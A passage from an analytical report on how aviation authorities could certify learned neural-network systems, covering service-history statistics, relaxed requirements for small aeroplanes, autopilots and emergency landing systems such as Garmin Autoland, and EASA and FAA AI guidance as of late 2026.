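The 250,000 hours are also a modest test on their own. If engines have shut down five times in that time, the 95% upper limit on the rate is 0.042 per 1,000 hours, about twice the required 0.02. The FAA compensates with further evidence and continued monitoring. The aircraft needs three independent sources of electrical power, a review of its other systems and a flight test with failed equipment. Under the earlier programme, an aircraft approved for 120 minutes at the higher shutdown rate could qualify for 180 minutes after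 a year of service.

ARSA (2024), a trade association for repair stations, quotes the rule that a fleet must keep its 12-month average engine shutdown rate within a set limit after approval. If a fleet exceeds its limit, the FAA asks the manufacturers what they are doing about it and can withdraw the approval. ETOPS flights by twin-engine aircraft grew from fewer than 1,000 a month in 1985 to more than 1,000 a day in 2004, while the shutdown rate fell to less than half its 1980s level.

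Manufacturers can also replace most or all of the service hours with tests. One route requires only 15,000 engine-hours, and another, which the FAA introduced with the Boeing 777, requires none. Both involve demanding tests of the propulsion system and applying lessons from the manufacturer's earlier aircraft. Experience with one engine is useful for the next because engineers can identify what broke and redesign it. Developers of neural networks can rarely trace a wrong answer to a particular part of the network.

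### Small drones and where they may fly

The FAA has certified some small drones largely through durability and reliability testing. The first, in 2022, was the Matternet M2 delivery drone. The manufacturer flies the drone throughout its intended range of weights, winds, temperatures and routes. No failure may cause it to crash, go out of control, leave its permitted area or make an emergency landing outside a planned recovery area. The certificate then limits the drone to the conditions for which the tests provide evidence.

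A hypothetical calculation shows why such limits can make a short record acceptable. Suppose a drone flies 1,000 hours without a failure, which supports a limit of 0.003 crashes per hour. Each crash endangers anyone within an area of ten square metres. Over farmland with ten people per square kilometre, the chance that someone is in that area is 1 in 10,000. The rate at which crashes endanger people is therefore at most:

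3 × 10⁻³ × 10⁻⁴ = 3 × 10⁻⁷ per flight hour

The same drone with the same record could endanger people 500 times as often over a city with 5,000 people per square kilometre. Most of the protection for people on the ground comes from the limit on where the drone flies. A similar limit can't protect an airliner's passengers, because they are on board wherever it flies.

### Ariane 501: proven software on a new trajectory

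The first Ariane 5 rocket, flight 501, destroyed itself shortly after launch on 4 June 1996. It had no learned component. Its guidance units used software that had worked on Ariane 4, including a function that aligned the units before launch. Ferrell and Ferrell, who drew on the inquiry board's report, explain that this function kept running after lift-off, when Ariane 5 no longer needed it, because of a requirement from an older launch sequence.

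Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed faster than Ariane 4 had. A value related to that speed exceeded 32,767, the most that the software's 16-bit variable could hold. The resulting error shut down the backup guidance unit and then the active one, which ran the same software. The flight computer treated the active unit's error data as flight data and swung the engine nozzles. The rocket turned more than 20 degrees away from its direction of flight, and its boosters began to break away.

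Another hundred successful Ariane 4 launches would not have revealed the problem, because none of them would have produced such a large value. Although the product was nearly the same on the new rocket, its inputs had changed. Ferrell and Ferrell think studying either the new rocket's operation or its environment could have revealed the fault. An applicant who compared the range of every input on the two rockets would have had a good chance of noticing it.

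A change can also be much harder to spot. Ferrell and Ferrell describe a Patriot air-defence system, again with conventional software, whose designers expected it to run for hours at a time. Crews kept it on for days while they waited for missiles, and a small clock error grew until the system failed to intercept a missile at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia. A list of operating conditions might easily leave out the time since the last restart, because that time matters only if something in the software accumulates.

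### The A320 recall

In late November 2025, Airbus and EASA told airlines to replace one version of the software in the computers that control the elevators and ailerons of A320-family aircraft. The month before, an A320 had pitched down without a command from its pilots. Airbus said intense solar radiation could corrupt data the flight controls needed. The recall affected about 6,000 aircraft, and on most, mechanics reinstalled the previous version of the software. These computers also had no learned component.

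The A320 family had been in service since 1988, but most of that flying was with earlier software versions. It was good evidence for those versions, but much weaker evidence of how the new one would respond to corrupted data. Solar radiation also varies, so a new version can fly for many hours before a strong burst occurs at a moment when it could cause harm.

The older version's record also made it a trusted fallback for airlines. A manufacturer of a learned component could provide a fallback too by keeping the previous network available, but only if the rest of the aircraft had not been changed to depend on the new one.

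### Ten encounters in ten million hours

A record can meet all the conditions and still contain little evidence about rare situations. Suppose a fleet has flown ten million hours without a dangerous failure, and one situation arises once per million hours. It might be a blocked speed probe during an approach in heavy rain. The system has met it about ten times. If it coped each time, the 95% upper limit p on its chance of failing in the next such encounter is given by:

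(1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.26

This is the same limit as for the emergency landing system after ten successful landings. Getting it below 1% would take about 300 encounters, or 300 million fleet hours.

Although the situation is rare, a 26% chance of failure when it occurs would add 2.6 × 10⁻⁷ failures per flight hour, which is 260 times the limit for a catastrophic failure condition. The rate could be higher on routes where the situation is more common.

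A system with broad scope faces many more of these situations because conditions can occur together. Suppose each of several conditions, such as a failed sensor, a sick passenger or a closed runway, is present during 1% of flight hours, independently of the others. Any given three will coincide in one hour per million. A system that has to handle five such conditions faces ten possible combinations of three, while one that has to handle 20 faces 1,140. The fleet has spent only about ten hours in each combination.

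Four of the 20 conditions can also coincide in 4,845 ways. Each combination arises in one hour per 100 million, so around 90% of them would never have occurred in the fleet's ten million hours. The zero-failure bound still limits the total failure rate to about 3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, but only for the same mixture of situations. A manufacturer that extends the system to new tasks changes that mixture and adds situations that the fleet could not have encountered.

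Real conditions are not independent. Bad weather closes runways and blocks probes at the same time, so some combinations are much more common than this calculation implies, and the fleet will have more experience of them. Others will be even rarer than it implies. Developers can use the service record to find which combinations it covers, and direct simulations and test flights at the rest.

### Retraining and the question of sameness

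A retrained network may no longer be the same product, so its earlier flight hours may not count. Even for conventional software, DO-178B did not settle when a change should restart the count of hours. Ferrell and Ferrell note that some methods of estimating reliability restart the count after a major change, while others try to correct for the change. A programmer who changes one function can at least show which other functions do not depend on it. But retraining usually changes weights throughout a network, so engineers cannot point to an unchanged part whose service history still applies.

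They can compare the two versions' answers instead. If a component does not influence its own inputs, a new version can fail dangerously only where the old one would have failed too or where their answers differ. This gives:

failure rate of new version ≤ failure rate of old version + rate of harmful differences

Suppose the old runway detector has flown ten million hours without a dangerous failure, which supports an upper limit of 3 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour. Engineers run the new network on 100,000 hours of representative recorded images and examine every difference between the two versions' outputs. If none is harmful, the rate of harmful differences is below 3 × 10⁻⁵ per hour with 95% confidence. The new version's limit is the sum of these two limits, which is about 100 times weaker than the old one. To keep most of the evidence from the old record, engineers would have to run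 the new network on images from most of those ten million hours, so they would need to have stored them.

Manufacturers retrain a network to change some of its answers, so engineers will have differences to judge. If the versions disagreed in one hour out of 1,000, then 100,000 recorded hours would leave engineers a manageable 100 hours of disagreement to review. The comparison works less well for a controller, because once the new version gives a different command, the recording no longer shows what that version would have encountered.

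### Shadow operation

A manufacturer can also build experience before a system has any authority. In shadow operation, the system runs on a real aircraft with live data, but its commands go only to a recorder. Mutuel and colleagues report that guidance for ground-based air traffic systems already lists shadow operation as a possible source of service experience.

Shadow operation suits the runway camera when its network only reports a position, because engineers can compare each reported position with satellite navigation or with where the aircraft landed. A thousand aircraft would provide three million flight hours a year, with real fog, dirt and unfamiliar runways. A wrong position would harm nobody, since the network would not be controlling the aircraft. The comparison needs a reliable reference, which engineers lack for decisions such as where to divert.

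Shadow operation is much less informative about a system that steers. The pilot keeps the aircraft on course whatever the shadow controller commands, so the record shows how large the controller's errors are, but not whether it would correct them or let them build up.

Shadow operation of an emergency landing system would show how often it activates by mistake, because the recorder can capture those decisions, but it would include no landings under the system's control.

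Shadow operation also does not show how the crew would respond. If Boeing had run MCAS in shadow mode, the recorder could have logged a false activation each time a sensor failed. But the stabiliser would not have moved, so nobody would have learned how pilots would cope when it did.

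## Relaxed requirements: what each one rests on, and when it stops holding

Applicants without a long service record can sometimes ask the authority for a relaxation, which is a lower requirement or an easier way of meeting one, granted because some stated feature limits the harm. For example, limits on where a certified drone may fly make a short test record acceptable. Authorities have also relaxed requirements for small aeroplanes, simple autopilots and displays that only inform the pilot. A developer may want the same relaxation for a learned system with more control of the aircraft, but that system may lack the feature that justified it.

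### Small aeroplanes and the limit of one in a million

The FAA's *System Safety Analysis and Assessment for Part 23 Airplanes* (2011) sets easier probability limits for most small aeroplanes. The FAA derived the easiest one in the same way as the British authority had derived 10⁻⁹ for airliners. Single-engine aeroplanes under 6,000 pounds had about one fatal accident per 10,000 flight hours in restricted visibility, and failures of their systems accounted for about a tenth of these. The FAA assumed that each aeroplane had about ten failure conditions that could be catastrophic:

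10⁻⁴ (fatal accidents per hour) × 1/10 (share due to systems) ÷ 10 (failure conditions) = 10⁻⁶ per flight hour

The resulting limit for light aeroplanes is a thousand times looser than the limit for airliners. A factor of 100 comes from light aeroplanes' worse accident record, and a factor of ten comes from their having fewer failure conditions. The FAA set stricter limits for heavier aeroplanes because they have fewer fatal accidents per flight hour.

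| Class | Typical aeroplane | Limit for a catastrophic failure condition, per flight hour | Assurance level of the primary system |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| I | One piston engine, up to 6,000 pounds | 10⁻⁶ | C |
| II | Turbine or several engines, up to 6,000 pounds | 10⁻⁷ | C |
| III | Over 6,000 pounds | 10⁻⁸ | B |
| IV | Commuter aeroplane | 10⁻⁹ | A |

For all four classes of aeroplane, the FAA kept the rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophe. It also pointed to factors that help pilots of the simplest aeroplanes cope with a failure, such as docile handling, a low stall speed and fewer flights in extreme weather.

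Cost was another reason. In an earlier edition, the FAA (1999) argued that certification costs were keeping terrain warnings and weather displays out of small aeroplanes, where they could prevent accidents. By 2011, it credited the four classes with a lower accident rate in Capstone, an Alaskan programme that demonstrated new avionics. Terrain warnings and weather displays inform pilots but do not replace them, so this record provides little evidence about automation that flies the aeroplane.

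The FAA also says that an aeroplane may need lower failure probabilities and higher assurance levels than its class normally requires if it has considerably more than ten catastrophic failure conditions, higher performance and many complex systems. Suppose automation that replaces the pilot adds 30 catastrophic failure conditions to an original ten. If each of the 40 only just met the limit of 10⁻⁶ per hour, their combined probability would be 4 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, four times what the FAA allowed for all systems together. To stay within that total, each condition would have to stay below 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour.

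Replacing the pilot also undermines the assumption that systems cause only a tenth of accidents. Pilots' decisions cause most accidents in small aeroplanes, and if a system makes those decisions, its bad decisions count as system errors. The authority could keep the budget of 10⁻⁵ for all systems, which would require the automated aeroplane to be about ten times safer than the aeroplanes in the FAA's data. It could instead raise the budget to 10⁻⁴ and accept today's accident rate, and the FAA's calculation gives no reason to prefer either option.

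The small-aeroplane levels could also weaken EASA's 2024 cap, which limits learned components to level C. On a Class I or II aeroplane, the FAA's table may require only level C for a function whose failure could be catastrophic, so the cap might not keep learned components out of that function.

A small aircraft can still face a strict limit. The International Federation of Airworthiness notes that EASA's special rules for vertical take-off and landing aircraft apply the 10⁻⁹ limit to the "Enhanced" category. Under these rules, the limit therefore depends on the aircraft's category and not on its weight alone.

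### Autopilots that a pilot can overpower

A conventional autopilot moves the controls with small electric motors called servos. In many small aeroplanes, a slip clutch connects each servo to the control cables and transmits force only up to a set limit. If the servo pushes the wrong way, the pilot can push harder, make the clutch slip and keep control.

The FAA grades a malfunction without warning according to the autopilot's authority. These are its example grades for Class I aeroplanes, with the limit for each:

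| Autopilot | Grade of the malfunction | Limit per flight hour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Limited authority over one axis, such as pitch | Major | 10⁻⁴ |
| Limited authority over several axes | Hazardous | 10⁻⁵ |
| Unlimited authority | Catastrophic | 10⁻⁶ |

The FAA classifies an autopilot's failure to respond to its disconnect switch as only a major failure condition, because it assumes that the pilot can overcome the clutches in both pitch and roll. If the pilot can easily reach the autopilot's circuit breaker, the classification drops to minor.

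The easier grades therefore depend on the pilot as well as the clutch. Applicants may assume a probability of one that the pilot responds correctly if the task is reasonable, meaning that the pilot has enough time, does not need exceptional skill or strength, and does not have to neglect other safety tasks. The FAA does not consider it feasible to calculate how often crews make mistakes.

Assuming that pilots always recover makes little difference when the limit on crashes is loose, but matters more as the limit gets stricter. Suppose an autopilot pushes hard in the wrong direction once every 10,000 hours and one pilot in 1,000 fails to recover. The resulting rate of 10⁻⁷ crashes per hour is a tenth of the limit for a Class I aeroplane, but 100 times the limit for an airliner.

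The FAA similarly classifies an electric trim runaway as major if a sound warns the pilot that the trim is moving. Without any indication, the runaway can be hazardous or catastrophic, depending on the phase of flight and how far the trim can move. This is why MCAS needed a new assessment when its authority grew.

This relaxation can stop holding for a learned controller even if its designers keep the clutches. Landing in strong gusts may take more force than the clutches transmit, and raising their limit would make the controller harder to overpower. A clutch also doesn't protect against a gentle command in the wrong direction, such as a slow turn towards a taxiway, which the pilot could easily overpower but first has to notice. Many fly-by-wire aircraft have no mechanical link through which a pilot could overpower the computer, and an aircraft without a pilot has nobody to do it.

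### Advice that the pilot can check

The FAA sets relaxed requirements for displays of nearby traffic because pilots remain responsible for looking out and avoiding other aircraft. It classifies the loss of such a display as minor, and misleading traffic information as minor or major, depending on what the alerts are for. It accepts weather displays on the condition that pilots use them to plan a route and not to steer around individual storms.

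The easier grade for advice depends on the pilot having another source of information, enough time to compare the two and a habit of doing so, not just on the display leaving the controls alone. The attitude display, which shows whether the wings are level and the nose is up or down, doesn't move the controls either. But the FAA grades misleading attitude information as catastrophic, because a pilot in cloud would follow it and could lose control.

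In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) applied similar reasoning to AI tools used by aviation organisations. A tool may need no qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. If people rely on the output without such a check, the tool needs qualification in proportion to the risk. EASA adds that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough by itself.

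One of the first learned functions that EASA approves may be advisory. CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper* reports that the agency's AI programme manager thought a learned traffic-detection system could be certified early in 2026, with continuous safety assessment in service.

But traffic detection is most useful when the pilot can't check it. Suppose a camera detects a small aircraft three kilometres away that the pilot cannot see. If the two aircraft are closing at 200 metres per second, the pilot has 15 seconds to find it or follow the system's advice without checking it. As pilots learn that the system usually detects more traffic than they do, they may stop looking.

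If a hypothetical system gives dangerous advice once in 1,000 hours and pilots catch 99 out of 100 cases, the rate of uncaught errors is 10⁻⁵ per hour. If pilots later catch only half the errors, the rate rises 50-fold to 5 × 10⁻⁴ per hour, although the software hasn't changed.

According to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, accepts AI as support but wants human operators to remain the only decision-makers. The association warns against rules that people could read as giving AI operational authority.

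### Emergency landing systems

An emergency landing system has broad authority but should almost never use it. The argument for relaxed requirements is that a flight whose only pilot has collapsed will probably crash without the system, so even an imperfect one improves the occupants' chances.

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that incapacitation occurs once per million flight hours and the system fails once in 100 uses:

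10⁻⁶ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁸ failed landings per flight hour

All of these flights would probably crash without the system, and 99 out of 100 land safely with it. The manufacturer can also test for this level of reliability. If the tests resembled real emergencies, about 300 landings without a failure would support a failure rate of at most one in 100 with 95% confidence.

Now suppose the same system makes every landing. The FAA notes that analysts commonly assume an average flight of one hour for small aeroplanes, so the system would land once per flight hour:

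1 × 10⁻² = 10⁻² failed landings per flight hour

That is a million times as many failures, and nearly all of them would happen on flights that a healthy pilot could have landed. To meet the limit of 10⁻⁸ for a Class III aeroplane, the system could fail no more than once in 100 million landings. Testing that directly would take about 300 million landings without a failure.

Even a system meant to land only in emergencies needs a separate, strict limit on false activation. If it takes over a normal flight by mistake and the pilots leave it on, a routine landing becomes one with a 1% chance of failure. At one false activation per 100,000 hours, this would add 10⁻⁷ failed landings per hour, ten times as many as in real emergencies. The 10⁻⁸ limit would allow only one false activation per million hours, and fewer if some occurred where the takeover itself could cause a crash.

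The FAA grades a stick pusher, which pushes the nose down to prevent a stall, separately for failing to act and for acting by mistake. Losing the device is a minor failure condition if the loss triggers a warning and the stall warning still works. Pushing the nose down at the wrong time may be catastrophic, depending on the phase of flight, or hazardous if the pilot can override the device or quickly disconnect it.

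Equipment that no rule requires gets similar relief. It does not have to work in all conditions, but its failure must not endanger the aircraft. The FAA lists automatic landing systems among the non-required systems that can still have major, hazardous or catastrophic failure conditions. An emergency landing system could therefore get relief even if it would not save every flight in an emergency, but its failure must not endanger a flight that was otherwise safe.

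### Garmin Autoland's first reported emergency

Garmin's Autoland is a certified system of this kind. King Air Magazine quotes a 2020 award that called it the first certified autonomous system to fly and land an aircraft in an emergency without human intervention. Its certification does not show which requirements the FAA applied or whether it relaxed any. The FAA's 2011 guidance indicates what relief such a system could claim, but it predates Autoland and so cannot show what the FAA granted Garmin. The argument that the flight would have been lost anyway is a plausible reason for relief, but the award does not show that the FAA relied on it when approving Autoland.

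On 20 December 2025, Autoland landed a Beechcraft King Air B200, a twin-engine turboprop from 1984, at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver. A workshop had installed the system that February. The aircraft had taken off from Aspen with two pilots and no passengers. According to FLYING Magazine's *Garmin Autoland Passes First Real World Test*, the cabin lost pressure at 23,000 feet and Autoland activated itself.

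Early reports suggested the pilots were incapacitated. Aviation A2Z's *Garmin Autoland Lands Plane But Pilots Were Not Incapacitated* (2025) reports that the operator denied this and that US authorities were reviewing the event. According to heise online's *Garmin Autoland lands King Air autonomously in emergency for the first time*, the pilots put on oxygen masks and decided to leave the system on. FLYING Magazine attributes their decision to the complex flying conditions. The FAA said in a statement, quoted in ABC News' *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system in 1st use* (2025), that the pilot lost communication with air traffic control and that the emergency system activated.

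Several outlets describe this as Autoland's first use in an emergency. The claim comes from Garmin, but Fliegerfaust's *Garmin Autoland system* quotes the company as calling it the first "start-to-finish" use, which would not rule out earlier activations that pilots had cancelled.

The landing is good evidence that Autoland can activate, choose an airport and land in a real emergency. It shows very little about how often Autoland would fail, because after one success in one use, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is still 95%. The aircraft was also still flyable. *King Air B200 Lands After Garmin Autoland Activation* (Thurber, 2025) reports that it flew on to Oklahoma City the next day at 11,000 feet. An engine fire or faulty sensors would have been a harder test.

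This case also differs from the one that justifies easier requirements, because two conscious pilots were on board and the flight was not necessarily lost without Autoland. They may well have been right to leave it on, and they could take over if it made a mistake. But if pilots begin to use an emergency system because conditions are difficult, it will land more aircraft that people could have landed safely themselves. An authority that assumed one use per million hours would have to revise its calculation.

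### The argument against carrying relaxations over

The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. An authority granted a relaxation because feature F limits the harm.
2. The broader system lacks F.
3. The earlier grant is therefore no reason to relax the requirements for the broader system.

The broader system may still deserve a relaxation for some other reason, but the applicant has to supply that reason. The table shows how the second premise applies to a system that flies the aircraft from take-off to landing.

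| Relaxation | Feature F | What the broader system lacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Easier limits for small aeroplanes | Few catastrophic failure conditions and simple systems | A small number of ways to cause a catastrophe |
| Lower grades for autopilots | Limited authority that the pilot can overpower | Any limit on the axes it commands, and possibly a pilot |
| Lower grades for advice | A pilot who can check it before acting | A check between its decision and its action |
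| Relief for emergency landing | Rare use on flights that are probably lost | Rare use, because it lands every flight |

The second premise isn't true of every system with broad control. A learned autopilot could command pitch, roll and engine power but still have clutches that an attentive pilot can overpower. It would lose the grade for a single axis but could keep the grade for limited authority. Designers could also preserve F, for instance by restricting the system to altitudes where the pilot has time to take over.

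The FAA relaxed the limits for small aeroplanes partly because of their accident record and simple design, and partly to get safety equipment into more cockpits. A broad learned system may lack the simple design but still prevent accidents, so the last reason could still apply to it.

### Whether prevented accidents can pay for new ones

A system that causes some accidents could still make flying safer by preventing more. Take the FAA's figure of 10⁻⁴ fatal accidents per hour for light aeroplanes, nine tenths of which had causes other than systems. Suppose a learned system prevents half of that nine tenths and causes 10⁻⁵ accidents per hour of its own:

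10⁻⁴ − 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ + 10⁻⁵ = 6.5 × 10⁻⁵ fatal accidents per hour

The total falls by 35%, even though the system alone reaches the FAA's limit for all system failures. If these figures were right, refusing to approve the system would lead to more deaths.

The result is much worse for airliners. The British authority's figure for the 1960s was 10⁻⁶ severe accidents per hour, with the same share due to systems. If the learned system again prevented half of the accidents not due to systems and caused 10⁻⁵ per hour of its own, the total rate would be more than ten times the original. A system cannot prevent more accidents than would otherwise occur, so this argument gets weaker as flying gets safer.

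The benefit is also easier to demonstrate in small aeroplanes. At the FAA's accident rate for light aeroplanes, a fleet would have about 27 fatal accidents from causes other than systems in 300,000 flight hours. If a learned system prevented half of them, the fleet would have about 14, and investigators could probably detect the difference. At the 1960s airliner rate, the expected numbers over the same hours would be 0.27 without the system and 0.14 with it, so either fleet would most likely have no such accidents.

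Even for small aeroplanes, the comparison has to be fair. Owners who pay for new automation may train more and fly newer aircraft, so they might have fewer accidents even without it. The system could also encourage pilots to set off in weather they would otherwise avoid.

### EASA's net safety benefit

EASA already has a policy that gives credit for prevented accidents. EASA's *Net Safety Benefit* (2021) allows it to lower the development assurance level by one for equipment that makes flying safer. EASA explains that certification traditionally considered what happens when equipment fails but gave no credit for the accidents it prevents. The policy isn't specific to learned systems, and it has several conditions:

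- The aircraft is a single-engine aeroplane in one of the two lightest classes or a small helicopter outside the stricter Category A.
- The equipment addresses a safety problem that EASA has identified in its annual review or its European safety plan.
- The equipment does not change what the aircraft may be used for, such as allowing it to fly in cloud when it previously could not.
- EASA does not accept level D for a catastrophic failure condition.

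The severity grades and allowed probabilities stay the same. An EASA board weighs the benefit against the risks case by case, and EASA acknowledges that this assessment is qualitative and somewhat subjective.

In June 2026, EASA published Proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper on AI for comment until 12 August. EASA (2026) says the draft extends its guidance to advanced automation and reinforcement learning. The announcement does not mention net safety benefit, but a personal blog post, *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), reports that the draft applies the idea to AI systems. According to the post, a dedicated board could grant a one-level reduction to a system that demonstrably makes operations safer, but never for "the most catastrophic failure conditions" and never below a fixed floor. This resembles the 2021 policy closely enough to be credible, but a blog's summary is weak evidence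 of the exact terms, and EASA could change the draft after consultation.

The exclusion of catastrophic conditions may be stricter than before. The 2021 policy rules out level D for catastrophic conditions, but its wording seems to let a helicopter function that needs level A drop to level B. The blog post does not report whether the older limits on aircraft type and use also apply. The limit on use matters most for broad automation, because a system that lets an aircraft fly without a pilot changes what the aircraft can be used for.

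The effect of a one-level reduction depends on the starting level. Going from A to B removes only two DO-178C objectives, while going from C to D removes 36, including those for low-level requirements, which a neural network cannot meet. Going from B to C could make approval possible for a learned component by bringing it within the cap in EASA's 2024 paper, if EASA keeps that cap and applies it to the reduced level.

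In its 2026 conference paper, EASA also said that introducing AI "cannot lower safety expectations". The 2021 policy is formally consistent with this because it leaves the allowed probability of a failure condition unchanged. But less assurance work gives the authority less reason to believe that the system meets that probability. The one-level reduction is easiest to defend when the system's benefit is large and a pilot can contain its failures. Broad automation without a pilot might offer a large benefit, but there would be no pilot to contain its failures.

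### Splitting a broad system into narrow functions

A developer might instead divide a broad system into parts and claim a relaxation for each. One part would control pitch, another roll, and others would choose the route or watch for traffic. If every part has limited authority, each might get a lower grade than the whole system would.

FAA guidance already prevents most attempts to relax requirements by splitting a system on paper. Applicants must examine a system's functions together, along with related functions in separate systems. In the FAA's examples, losing communication is minor and losing primary navigation information is major, but losing all navigation and communication is hazardous. Similarly, an autopilot malfunction in one axis is major, but one in several axes is hazardous. On a Class III aeroplane, the limit is 10⁻⁵ per hour for major failures and 10⁻⁷ per hour for hazardous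 ones. Without the rule, a developer could split the autopilot in two and allow each half to fail 100 times as often as the whole.

The objection is stronger if the parts are separate. A traffic detector and a runway detector with different cameras, computers and training data are less likely to fail together, and a pilot could still check each one. But if both send their results to a program that decides where the aircraft goes, that program has broad authority, and its developer would have to assess it as a broad system even if every part that supplies its data qualifies for relaxed requirements.

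### Narrow success as evidence

A system's success in a narrow role is some evidence that it will work in a broader one. The FAA accepts similarity to an earlier system as part of an argument for approval, and gives it more weight as experience grows. For hazardous and catastrophic failure conditions in complex systems, it asks for a high degree of similarity in both design and application. Moving a runway detector from a display to the flight controls changes its application, even if the design stays the same.

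The detector's record can still help estimate how often it is wrong. Suppose it has run for a million hours as an advisory display without a dangerous error, and its manufacturer recorded every output and checked it against a reliable reference. By the zero-failure bound, its rate of dangerous errors is probably below 3 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. That figure can also apply to the new use if the cameras, airports and weather are similar.

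However, the record does not change the error rate allowed in the new use. When the detector only gave advice that pilots checked, one dangerous error every 10,000 hours might have been acceptable, and its record is about 30 times better than that. If it steers a Class III aeroplane and one error could cause a crash, the limit is 10⁻⁸ per hour. The record falls short of that limit by a factor of 300, so the manufacturer would need either about 300 million hours without a dangerous error or a safeguard that catches nearly all such errors.

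## How a standard for broad learned automation could be designed

As of October 2026, no adopted standard specified how much evidence a learned system needs before it takes broad control of an aircraft. The authorities had temporary limits, proposals and drafts, which left several basic design choices open.

### The rules in late 2026

Issue 02 of EASA's concept paper, published in March 2024, caps components trained on labelled examples at level C and those trained on unlabelled data at level D. EASA's reasons are that its experience is limited and that applicants have no established way to meet some of the hardest objectives for the most critical systems. It intends to revisit the caps as experience grows.

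EASA can make the concept paper, which is not law, binding on a project through a special condition, a rule written for designs that the general rules do not cover. One such condition, EASA's *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* (2022), requires the applicant to meet every applicable objective in the concept paper. In *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, Dubois expected the first approvals to be for runway-overrun alerts and then traffic detection. In September 2026, EASA still described AI assistance to flight crews as under exploration.

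EASA took the first step towards formal rules on 10 November 2025 with Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, which responds to the European Union's AI Act. According to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence AI Consultation* (2025), the proposal prepares for rules on AI assistance (EASA's Level 1) and human-AI teaming (Level 2). EASA told Halldale that the proposal initially limits how critical an AI system can be and bars safety-related systems from learning in service. Developers would instead retrain a model on the ground and introduce the new version through a controlled, documented change.

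Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation* reports that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply the general framework to the rules for each area of aviation. EASA's list of its recent work for a September 2026 conference included the first proposal but not the second, which had apparently not appeared by then.

Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, published in June 2026, extends the guidance to reinforcement learning and to Level 3, where EASA says the human user may be elsewhere or absent during the operation. The blog post *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* describes two forms of oversight for such systems: remote oversight, in which a person steps in only when the system raises an alert, and delegated oversight, in which a separate machine monitors the system instead of a person. The post adds that developers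 could use ready-made language models, but only under strict limits on criticality. EASA's announcement confirms the wider scope but does not include these details.

A machine overseer would be hard to certify because it would need nearly as much scope as the system whose decisions it judges. If the overseer also learned from data, the authority would need separate grounds for trusting it.

The FAA has no fixed cap on criticality. Its 2024 roadmap starts with functions whose failure has minor effects and moves to more critical ones as experience grows. For each project, the FAA and the applicant agree on the evidence in an issue paper, as they did for Collins Aerospace's altitude network. The FAA thought that, with focused research, authorities might agree on methods for highly critical frozen models within three to five years, between 2027 and 2029. It scheduled draft policy for late 2024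 and position papers on particular uses for early 2026, but set no date for general guidance.

The UK Military Aviation Authority's *Use of Artificial Intelligence within Systems and Equipment* (2025) has no fixed cap either. The authority recommends conventional monitors, frozen models and a defined operating domain. It agrees the approach with each applicant and expects the safety case to include the remaining risks and any doubts about how well they can be quantified.

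The joint standard ED-324/ARP6983 was still a draft. In 2025, Bezzecchi and colleagues expected it in mid-2026 and reported that the committee had not agreed on guidance for levels A and B. In October, the committee's web page, EUROCAE's *Artificial Intelligence*, gave a target of 31 December 2026. A study of what reinforcement learning would require is due in June 2027.

| Document | Most critical learned part | Changes after approval | Status in October 2026 |
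| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EASA, Issue 02 | Level C with labelled training data, level D without | New version needs assurance | In use through special conditions |
| EASA, NPA 2025-07 | Limited at first | Controlled updates, no learning in service | Proposal |
| FAA, 2024 roadmap | No fixed limit, low criticality first | Each new version needs assurance | Strategy, applied project by project |
| Military Aviation Authority, 2025 notice | No fixed limit, but designers should reduce criticality | Frozen models recommended | In effect as guidance |
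| EUROCAE and SAE, ED-324/ARP6983 | Level C | Frozen models only | Draft |

### A prescribed process or a safety case

A standard can list the work developers must do, as DO-178C does. Applicants then know what to produce, and if the FAA and EASA accept the same list, nobody has to certify a system twice. Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that the cost of duplicate certification would probably keep learned systems out of aircraft. But a list is useful only if its authors know which activities make a system safe, and the ED-324 committee has not agreed on them for levels A and B.

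With a safety case, the applicant chooses the evidence and argues from it that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. This suits new designs better. The FAA and NASA are exploring a form of it based on three "overarching properties", which would mean the following for the runway camera:

- **Intent:** The written requirements describe what a safe landing needs. A requirement to find runways that forgets closed ones lacks this property.
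- **Correctness:** The network meets those requirements throughout its operating domain.
- **Innocuity:** Anything the network does beyond its requirements causes no unacceptable harm.

The FAA considers innocuity the largest challenge for AI. Nobody can find a learned habit, such as relying on grass, by inspecting the weights, so the applicant would have to argue that monitors and backups make such habits harmless.

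A safety case also makes it easy for applicants to persuade themselves that their system is safe. Boeing made this kind of argument when it graded a false activation of MCAS as major, and each of its reasons seemed plausible on paper. To counter this risk, the Military Aviation Authority wants continued monitoring for evidence against the safety case. An authority could also pay a separate team to look for flaws in the argument before approval.

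A standard could combine the two approaches. The draft standards already cover data, training and testing well enough to serve as a list of required work for each component. The standard would also need to require a safety case showing how the components, safeguards and crew together keep the aircraft safe, because this varies too much between designs for a list to cover.

### Failure effects, authority and scope

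A system's development assurance level depends on the worst effect its failure could have. This partly accounts for authority, since a system that can move the controls further can usually do more harm, and one scale is simpler than several. However, the scale stops at level A, which covers catastrophic failures. A controller that works for three minutes per landing and automation that runs the whole flight could both be at level A, although the second would have to handle far more situations.

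EASA proposes to classify AI systems by their level of authority, with safety impact as a further criterion. By authority it means who makes the decisions, so a system's level would stay the same if it were allowed to move a control further. A standard could require the approval to list every element of the system's authority, including which controls it can move, how far it can move them, and how the pilot can stop it. Any increase in that authority would require a new safety assessment. Applied to MCAS, a conventional system, this rule would have required Boeing to reassess it when the company raised the limit on stabiliser movement.

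Manufacturers could object that they would have to reassess harmless adjustments. The authority could exempt small changes, but it would have to compare each new version with the last one that was fully assessed. If it exempted increases below 10% and compared each version only with the previous one, ten increases of 9% would raise the limit by 137% without any reassessment.

The standard should also require a record of the conditions in which the automation is approved to operate. When a manufacturer adds a condition such as snow, it should test snow in combination with the conditions already approved.

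### A cap on criticality or credit for monitors

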